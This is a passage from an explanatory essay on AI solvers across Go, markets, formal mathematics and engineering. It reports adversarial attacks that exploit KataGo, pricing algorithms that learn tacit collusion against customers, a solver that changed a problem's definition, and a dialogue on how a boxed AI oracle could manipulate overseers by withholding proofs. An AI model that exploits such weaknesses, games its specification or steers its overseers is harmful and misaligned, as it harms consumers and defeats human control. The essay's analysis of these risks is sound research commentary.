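3. It chooses a move on the basis of the search, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
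4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the choices of the search, and its estimated chances closer to the results of the games.
5. The new network plays the next batch of games.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose by itself. When the network learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from a better guess.

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games and beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules, then beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts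 AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, at 5,185, while no human Go player has passed 3,900. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 should win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

Self-play also replaces the vague goal of playing Go well with the precise goal of beating the program's own latest version, which improves with every round. But the score measures success only against opponents that play much like the program.

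### Beating KataGo without playing well

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the *adversary*, to beat one opponent, KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. They used KataGo's own training method, except that the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

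The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

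They repeated the attack on the corrected program and obtained a much stronger adversary. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. But human amateurs beat the adversary by playing ordinary Go.

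People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which was the task for a million Einsteins in the thought experiment. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

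KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary stopped winning, but began winning again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others: nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table gives the win rates of adversaries that use ring attacks.

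| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same, with far more search | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo of May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

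At 10 million visits, KataGo would take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and it still lost most of its games, although the researchers played only 50 at that setting. The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. New variants kept succeeding, even though people see little difference between them and can teach a beginner to avoid the trap. Since the transformer failed in the same way, the researchers suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program seldom meets an opponent unlike itself.

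An attacker usually needs a copy of the program to train against, and KataGo is free to download. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without further training. Those rates are still far higher than would be expected of a player that loses to amateurs. A perfect player would have no such weakness, but a structure-dependent solver can, so its record against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how it performs in the worst case.

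### What engines did to the players

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Their index compares a player's chance of winning after their move with their chance after KataGo's best move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

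Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on the index than familiar moves. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, so the gap shrank to 0.09. Memorising the engine's choices can't explain all of the improvement, because quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody had seen before.

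*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that isolates the effect of Go engines from other changes in 2016 and 2017 better than a before-and-after comparison can. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The same review reports that after a free engine appeared in early 2017, move quality rose by half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

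Grading players with an engine they may have trained with is somewhat circular, because a player who copies its preferred moves will score well even where those moves are wrong. A change in style may also have begun earlier. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the outcome in one part of the board depends on other parts in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" started to rise around 2008, when Go programs were improving but still far weaker than the best players. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high. Players now accept more unresolved fights, though they still make more errors as the fights accumulate.

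Play can become more novel for each player while becoming less varied overall. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match an engine's, and Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier work that found players converging on fewer patterns. Serious players now routinely prepare with engines, so two opponents may well have studied the same advice from the same program.

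This makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose an honest professional matches the engine's first choice on 40% of moves, the average in Shin and colleagues' data. Over 30 moves, if each is independent, the player will match it 12 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. A cheat who copies every move will match it 30 times and be easy to detect, but one who consults the engine on only three critical moves will average 13.8, well within the normal range. It would take about 20 such games for the cheat's expected total to be three standard deviations above an honest player's. Statistical screening in chess therefore also takes into account which moves players of the same rating normally find, and organisers rely on banning phones and searching players.

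In poker, where players can't see each other's cards, the best strategy is partly random. Suppose a player bets 100 into a pot of 100. If one bet in three is a bluff, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding, since a call gains 200 against a bluff and loses 100 otherwise. A solver calculates such proportions for thousands of situations. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for a two-player version of the game that was so close to perfect that no one could tell the difference in a lifetime of play. Online poker sites forbid players to consult a solver during a hand, but the rule is hard to enforce when people play at home. Players who break it can win money from their opponents, rather than the rating points usually at stake when someone cheats at chess.

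Engines haven't driven people away from board games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes them as a boon to Go, because AlphaGo's victory brought publicity and good teaching tools followed. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, 25 years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, although the pandemic and a popular television series contributed a lot to its growth. Some players were discouraged. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and cited unbeatable programs as one reason.

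### Auctions, markets and war

A solver's success at a game doesn't automatically carry over to other problems. The notes *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* point out that even a perfect solution to one class of problem may not help with the most similar classes. Auctions, pricing, trading and war resemble games because each side's best choice depends on what the others do. But in chess and Go, the rules are complete, one player's gain is the other's loss, and only the players have anything at stake.

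A sealed-bid auction has exact rules, but a bidder still has to estimate how much the others will offer. Suppose an item is worth €80 to a bidder who has one rival and assumes the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between €0 and €50. Under that model, the best bid is €40, which wins 80% of the time and earns €32 on average. If the rival's bids are actually spread evenly between €40 and €80, a bid of €40 never wins, and the best bid is €60, with an average profit of €10. A perfect solver given the original model would still return €40, because the error is in the specification.

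In trading, the solver itself can also make the model out of date. A scoring program can test a trading strategy on last year's prices, but those prices don't react to the strategy's orders, as live prices do. Other traders also watch for predictable behaviour. They may have no copy of the program to train against, but they can see how the market moves when it trades, and a strategy with an excellent average record may still have a weakness like KataGo's.

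In pricing, solvers can do well at someone else's expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which each seller left its prices to a learning algorithm. In every period, the algorithm received the previous prices, set a new one, and learned which choices brought its seller the most profit over time. The algorithms could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate. On a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is what the sellers would earn by acting as a single monopolist, two algorithms reached about 85%, three reached 64%, and four reached 56%. If each seller would earn €100,000 under competition and €150,000 under monopoly, 85% corresponds to €142,500.

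The researchers also forced one algorithm to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back over several periods, so undercutting was unprofitable. Unlike in Go, both solvers could gain at once, and they did so because customers paid higher prices. The simulated market was simple, with steady demand, and the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in real shops. It does show that high prices can arise without any agreement between sellers, the usual target of competition law.

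Military planning is the least like a board game. The designers of a war game have to decide how far a missile flies, how long supplies last and when a unit gives up, and a solver will exploit any mistake in those choices. A real enemy can also do things that aren't legal moves in the simulation. Planners could train adversaries against their own program, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo, and would probably find some weaknesses before an enemy did. But those adversaries could only make moves that the simulation allows. The simulation's score would also count harm to civilians only if the designers had included it.

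## Mathematics and proof

Mathematics has exact rules, like chess, but no opponent, so a proof is a single argument that anyone can check from beginning to end. Formal solvers should therefore be good at finding proofs. Mathematicians spent much of 2026 working out what to do with the proofs solvers found.

### Gödel's letter

In March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann to ask how hard it is to find a proof. He described a machine that determines whether a formula F has a proof n symbols long, and asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n. If it grew only in proportion to n, or even to n², he wrote, a machine could replace all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Mathematicians could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, it would make no sense to think about the problem any longer.

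The limit on length makes the number of candidate proofs finite. Without it, no program could determine in every case whether a formula has a proof, because a search that has found nothing so far might still succeed later. Checking each candidate is fast, since every line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Gödel's problem therefore belongs to NP. It is also as hard as any problem in NP, so he had in effect asked whether P equals NP about 15 years before other theorists defined the question.

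For a formal solver, the scoring program is the proof checker, which returns 1 for a valid proof of the statement F and 0 for anything else. Brute force is hopeless because an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, and a score of 0 doesn't show how close a failed attempt was to a valid proof.

### From a statement to a checked proof

A *proof assistant* gives a search more information. In Lean, the one most recent AI systems use, the user writes the statement in a formal language and proves it in steps, and after each step Lean displays what is left to prove. Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers m and n is even. The first step writes m as a + a and n as b + b. Lean then displays the remaining goal, which is to find a number c such that (a + a) + (b + b) = c + c. The next step supplies a + b, and a built-in arithmetic routine proves that the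 two sides are equal. At the end, a small program called the *kernel* checks the whole proof against the axioms, in the same way whether the steps came from a person, a language model or chance.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with the self-play method of AlphaZero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes the system. Its developers needed far more problems in Lean than people had written, so they used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training because a wrong translation is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

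A neural network then takes what is left to prove as input, suggests possible next steps, and estimates how much work remains. A tree search follows the promising steps, much as KataGo follows promising moves. Unlike a move in Go, a proof step can split a goal into several parts that all have to be proved, so the search rates a branch by its hardest part. When Lean accepts a proof or disproof, the network trains on it and makes better suggestions in the next round.

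For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and easier versions, and trains on them before returning to the original. The variants provide some of the guidance that the checker doesn't provide, since a method that works on an easy version may also work on the hard one.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A companion system for geometry solved a fourth, and together they earned 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the search took up to three days.

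Many later systems start with an argument in ordinary language. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* describes a January 2026 case in which GPT-5.2 Pro wrote a proof and another AI tool, Aristotle, translated it into Lean. Aristotle automatically fixed minor errors in the proof.

### Tests with known answers and with open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the original 48, or 13%. Epoch released a revised set of 43 problems in June 2026. A program checks only the final answer, so a correct answer earns full marks even if the reasoning behind it is faulty. The people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

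Open problems are a better test of whether a solver can find something new, provided they really are open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had instead found solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, had missed. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation".

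Bloom later helped build a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Each is stated in Lean, and a model has to prove or disprove it. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other leading models settled none. At Astra's rate, each solution costs about $10,000.

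The researchers also gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. The table includes its successes from all attempts.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If no two subsets of n whole numbers have the same sum, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if each finite part is very nearly two-colourable? | No, if "very nearly" is strict enough | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
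| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from n numbers always involve many more than log n different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Does every fraction between 1 and 2 describe how fast the links can grow when some two-colourable pattern is forbidden? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős's Problem 1 dates from 1931, when he was 18, and concerns sets of n positive integers whose subsets all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős thought that the largest member could not be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ, although the proof does not show how large n has to be.

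The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, and 172 of them, on 56 other conjectures, found nothing. Kernel-checked proofs leave little doubt that the five results are correct. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that mathematicians haven't yet properly "digested" them, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method. By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them by an OpenAI release earlier that month.

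### OpenAI's claims of September and October 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved it can. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI set the model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems, and up to 10,000 copies exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours. They found a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit. Producing and checking a Lean version of the proof took another 17 hours.

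According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but they still had to examine it. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize only after publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and broad acceptance. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

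On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The same model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about one family for every 11 problems, but this ratio is not a success rate, because some families may answer several problems and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant.

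About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

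The boldest claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and, in another manuscript, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times described both as unconfirmed. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release. The group noted that the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions but did not endorse the solutions.

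### When the formal statement isn't the theorem

The kernel can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to compare that statement with the question people meant to ask, because small differences can matter. One conjecture in Bloom's selection holds that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. But if a translator writes the conjecture in Lean with whole-number division, which rounds down, then 4/n is 0 for every n above 4, and so are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The equation becomes 0 = 0 + 0 + 0, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof of the mistranslated statement.

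Mathematicians can also leave a question ambiguous. Erdős's problem 741 mentions the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which is the share of all whole numbers that it contains. For some sets, this share never settles on one value. For example, numbers with an odd number of digits make up 91% of the numbers up to 999 but only 9% of those up to 9,999. A translator has to choose between an exact density, which such sets lack, and the highest or lowest value to which the share keeps returning. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved the exact reading and proved the "highest" reading, while the "lowest" one remains open.

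A solver may change the question, as the AlphaEvolve program did when it redefined the length of a list. The Erdős benchmark guards against this with a checker called Comparator, which requires the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy. Comparator also rejects extra axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. These checks can't detect an error in the trusted copy. An AI pipeline translated 18 of the 68 conjectures, and Bloom reviewed those translations. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff weren't Lean experts and that errors might remain, and said it was looking for more reviewers.

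Checking a statement is still far less work than checking a proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation means comparing 12 formal statements with the intended theorems instead of reading 249 pages. The definitions behind those statements need checking too, but most come from Lean's shared library, which many people have already used.

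Even a faithful translation may not give people the theorem they care about most. The Clay Institute poses the Navier–Stokes problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that allow an outside force on the fluid. Proving either would meet the institute's terms but leave open whether a fluid can break down without such a force.

### Proofs nobody understands

A correct proof of the right theorem may still teach people very little. In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996, William McCune's program EQP proved that they are, after about eight days of searching. A commenter on the post *Asking Precise Questions* recalled that the proof made no intuitive sense, and that it took about two years before someone understood it well enough to write a version that did. The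 post's author expected worse from a powerful solver, such as a 100-page formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is harder to understand than proving the hypothesis from scratch. He argued that society wants to advance human mathematics more than it wants proofs of hard theorems.

The October manuscripts gave that worry some support. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of them as AI garbage that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a senior colleague had tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

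Formal proofs can be much longer than informal ones, which makes them even harder to read. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. According to Epoch AI's announcement, the proof was 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the Lean version's length came from one deep theorem that the paper could cite but that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

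AI tools can also make proofs easier to read. After Aristotle checked the proof from January 2026, people used several tools to turn it back into ordinary language, fill gaps and connect it to earlier research. The mathematician Terence Tao judged the final version close to an acceptable standard for a research paper. A human expert can sometimes go further. While trying to understand Astra's disproof of problem 1, Bloom found he could restate it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which seemed more natural to him.

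### Refereeing and the work of mathematicians

People can't referee proofs as fast as solvers can write them. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Adamczewski and Bloom cite this round as an example of how much effort grading takes. At the same rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 1,400 to 2,200 referee reports. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

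Lean could spare referees from checking each step, but they would still have to judge whether the result is new and worth publishing. Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody can tell how reliable the solver is or which kinds of problem it fails to solve.

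Mathematicians disagree about what the release means for their profession. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era. The Association for Human Mathematics described it as a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Some also worry about sharing unfinished ideas with an AI company. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on problems closely related to Navier–Stokes and had used OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it became public. But The Pioneer reports that the company couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

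If solvers take over more of the proving, mathematicians may spend more time choosing questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them. But AI systems may come to choose questions too. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspected the model had posed them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

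### The provability oracle

The same distinction between stating theorems and proving them underlies an older dispute about AI safety. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an Arbital dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Alice suggests building an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that it could manipulate the people who read its answers, so Alice keeps adding restrictions. In her final design, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI looks for a proof from the standard axioms of set theory. A mechanical verifier checks the proof and outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys the verifier, so nobody reads anything the AI wrote.

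Bob agrees that this might be safe, but says it is now useless. Alice could find out whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, but he asks how that would save the world. He thinks some fields of mathematics would jump decades ahead, but AI alignment research would gain a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. If the AI were allowed to suggest theorems, it could influence how people design later AI systems, and the danger would return. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who proposes a restricted AI should explain exactly how they would use it to save the world, because trying to do so often reveals that the plan is unsafe or useless.

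A comment under the dialogue points out that the oracle is equivalent to a good SAT solver. With the bit-by-bit trick, people could use it to extract a whole design, so the oracle can do much more than settle famous conjectures. But this weakens the safety argument. A "1" from the verifier is reliable, but a "0" may only mean that the AI chose not to give a proof. If many designs would satisfy the request, an AI with its own aims could steer people towards one of them by withholding proofs. It would have much less influence if only one answer were possible, or if the user also demanded a proof of every "no".

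Bob also sets a very high standard. He wants a use that would protect the world from other, more dangerous AI systems, and he doesn't count ordinary scientific progress. Commenters on *Asking Precise Questions* disagreed about this too. One wanted to use the box for protein folding and for containing plasma in a fusion reactor. Another replied that such benefits are short-term, and that better technology makes it easier to do irreversible damage.

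### What people can formalise today

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* proposes 20 uses for such an oracle, in response to the charge that it would be useless. Its author assumes that the oracle accepts problems stated about as precisely as those in a Mathematical Olympiad, translates them into formal language, and returns a proof with a readable summary. The table compares some of the proposals with what people can write down now.

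| Proposal | Can someone state it formally? |
|---|---|
| Settle the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about whole numbers | Yes, in a line or two |
| Find the trading program with the best returns on past data | Yes, but the score guarantees nothing about future prices |
| Design the best chip for a language model | Largely, given an accurate simulator of the chip |
| Prove that a code with short keys resists quantum computers | Yes, but a proof would also show that P and NP differ |
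| Build an image generator that never reproduces its training images | Only after defining "reproduce"; a simple pixel-by-pixel comparison would miss a shifted copy |
| Build a chatbot that is helpful, harmless and honest | No, because nobody has an adequate definition |
| Call an AI aligned if simulated humans, given unlimited time, approve of its effects | No, because nobody can simulate a person |
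| Determine whether God exists | No, because it depends on evidence and on a complete theory of physics |

Critics in the comments made much the same complaint. One said that a theorem prover normally receives a problem that is already formal, so the list assumes the hardest part is already done. Another thought only the chatbot was approachable as a research plan, and only after someone had defined the three adjectives. The post's author replied that the list was meant to refute the claim that mathematical provers wouldn't help at all, not to be practical. Perhaps two or three of the items, the author added, would suit systems built before the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away.

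That narrower point seems right. Part of the assumption has since come true, because AI systems now translate many mathematical statements into Lean. But those statements already had precise meanings that Bloom could check the translations against. "Harmless" has no such meaning, so a better translator wouldn't solve the problem.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose a use for the provability oracle that Bob doesn't consider in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want a powerful AI to write programs together with proofs that the programs obey rules chosen by people. A simple checker would then verify each proof, so it would hardly matter if nobody could follow it. Nobody would need to trust the AI either, since even a hostile superintelligence can't prove something false. They also want researchers to extract what neural networks have learned and turn it into ordinary code that a checker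 can handle, and hardware that won't run code without the required proof.

The plan works best for rules about the program itself. "This program never writes outside its own memory" is a precise statement, and programmers have proved such statements for small but important pieces of software. Some rules about neural networks are precise too, because a network is a long but exact calculation. One such rule is that, for a given photograph of a stop sign, no change of up to 1% in the brightness of any pixel alters the network's answer. Existing tools can prove this for small networks, but the proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as a sticker on the sign.

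It is much harder to prove that a machine follows a rule about the outside world than a rule about its own software. A laboratory could prove that the software of its DNA-making machine rejects every sequence on a published list of dangerous viruses. It couldn't prove that the machine will never make anything dangerous, because that would require a formal account of how every possible sequence affects the human body. Even the proof about the list holds only if the machine's chips behave as their designers modeled them and nobody has tampered with them.

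## Physical design and engineering

A proof is valid once Lean's kernel accepts it, but a bridge design can get a high score from a program and still be unsafe. To score a physical design, the user needs either a simulator, a program that predicts how the object will behave, or an experiment on the object itself. The solver receives only the resulting score. Simulators are fast but sometimes wrong. Experiments are slow, expensive and a little noisy, but they can reveal effects that nobody thought to put in the simulator.

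### Can anyone write the problem down?

In the thread under *Asking Precise Questions*, the optimist who suggested using the box for protein folding and fusion plasma also expected it to help design new technology. A sceptic replied that nobody can yet write down the dynamics of physical systems well enough, but conceded that an optimiser would solve many subproblems and considerably speed up new developments in nearly every field.

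Both examples have since seen progress. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and one precise version of the folding problem asks for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. The formulas for the energy are approximate, and the number of arrangements is enormous. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, mostly avoided the physics by learning from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. It predicts many new structures about as accurately as an experiment would. In the thought experiment's terms, DeepMind asked for a program that predicts the data. The optimist had picked a good problem, but the sceptic was right that nobody could write down the dynamics well enough, so DeepMind needed the measurements.

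In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in a simulator, then used it to hold plasma in several shapes inside a real tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. Simulation was practical because physicists know the equations that relate the plasma's shape to the magnetic field, and a computer can solve them quickly enough for training. Turbulence, which lets heat leak out of the plasma, is much harder to simulate, and building a power plant involves many problems besides controlling the plasma's shape.

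### The design loop

Engineers usually combine simulators and experiments. Suppose a company wants a quieter fan blade:

1. The solver proposes 10,000 shapes.
2. A fast simulator scores each shape in a minute, which takes one computer a week.
3. The company keeps the best 100 and runs a slower, more detailed simulator on them.
4. It builds the best five blades and measures their noise.
5. Its engineers compare the measurements with the predictions, correct the simulator and start again.

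A better solver mainly helps with the first step. If the simulator treats the blades as rigid, a stronger search may find shapes that are quiet only because they can't bend in the simulation, much as the search for a light shelf arm found one that would buckle. The company will discover the error only when it builds the blades, and it gets just five measurements per round. In much of computing, by contrast, the evaluator is fast and nearly exact, so the last two steps take little time and the loop can run thousands of times.

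### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve works mainly on formally specified problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how the system uses two language models to rewrite programs, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to make better suggestions.

A call to a language model takes much longer than scoring a typical mathematical object. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mostly evolved programs that search for an answer, instead of programs that construct one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and is scored on the best answer it finds. A single call to the model can start a search through millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model samples, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. On one simple problem, a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars, but it couldn't find the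 most elaborate constructions for a harder one. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding combinations of standard ideas that people hadn't had time to try, and is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method multiplies pairs of numbers 64 times. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported a method that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

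The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because the method also works on blocks within blocks. A 4,096×4,096 matrix has six levels of blocks, so the new method needs 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12% fewer. Anyone can confirm with simple algebra that the 48 products combine into the right answer, without having to trust AlphaEvolve.

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that the 48-multiplication method had much practical value. The method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and each complex multiplication takes three real multiplications, so the true count for real matrices would be between 50 and 144. University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* gives a 2025 variant that also uses 48 multiplications but has no complex coefficients. Davis's other doubt still applies: the saving matters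 only when multiplications make up most of a calculation's work, which he thought was rare. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem.

The savings in Google's own computing are easier to value. Google DeepMind says a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one part of the code for training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, so that part must have accounted for only about 5% of it. Another proposal removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, and engineers accepted it after checking that the circuit still computed the same function. These are the company's own figures. Davis found them impressive but said Google had published too little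 for him to assess them in depth.

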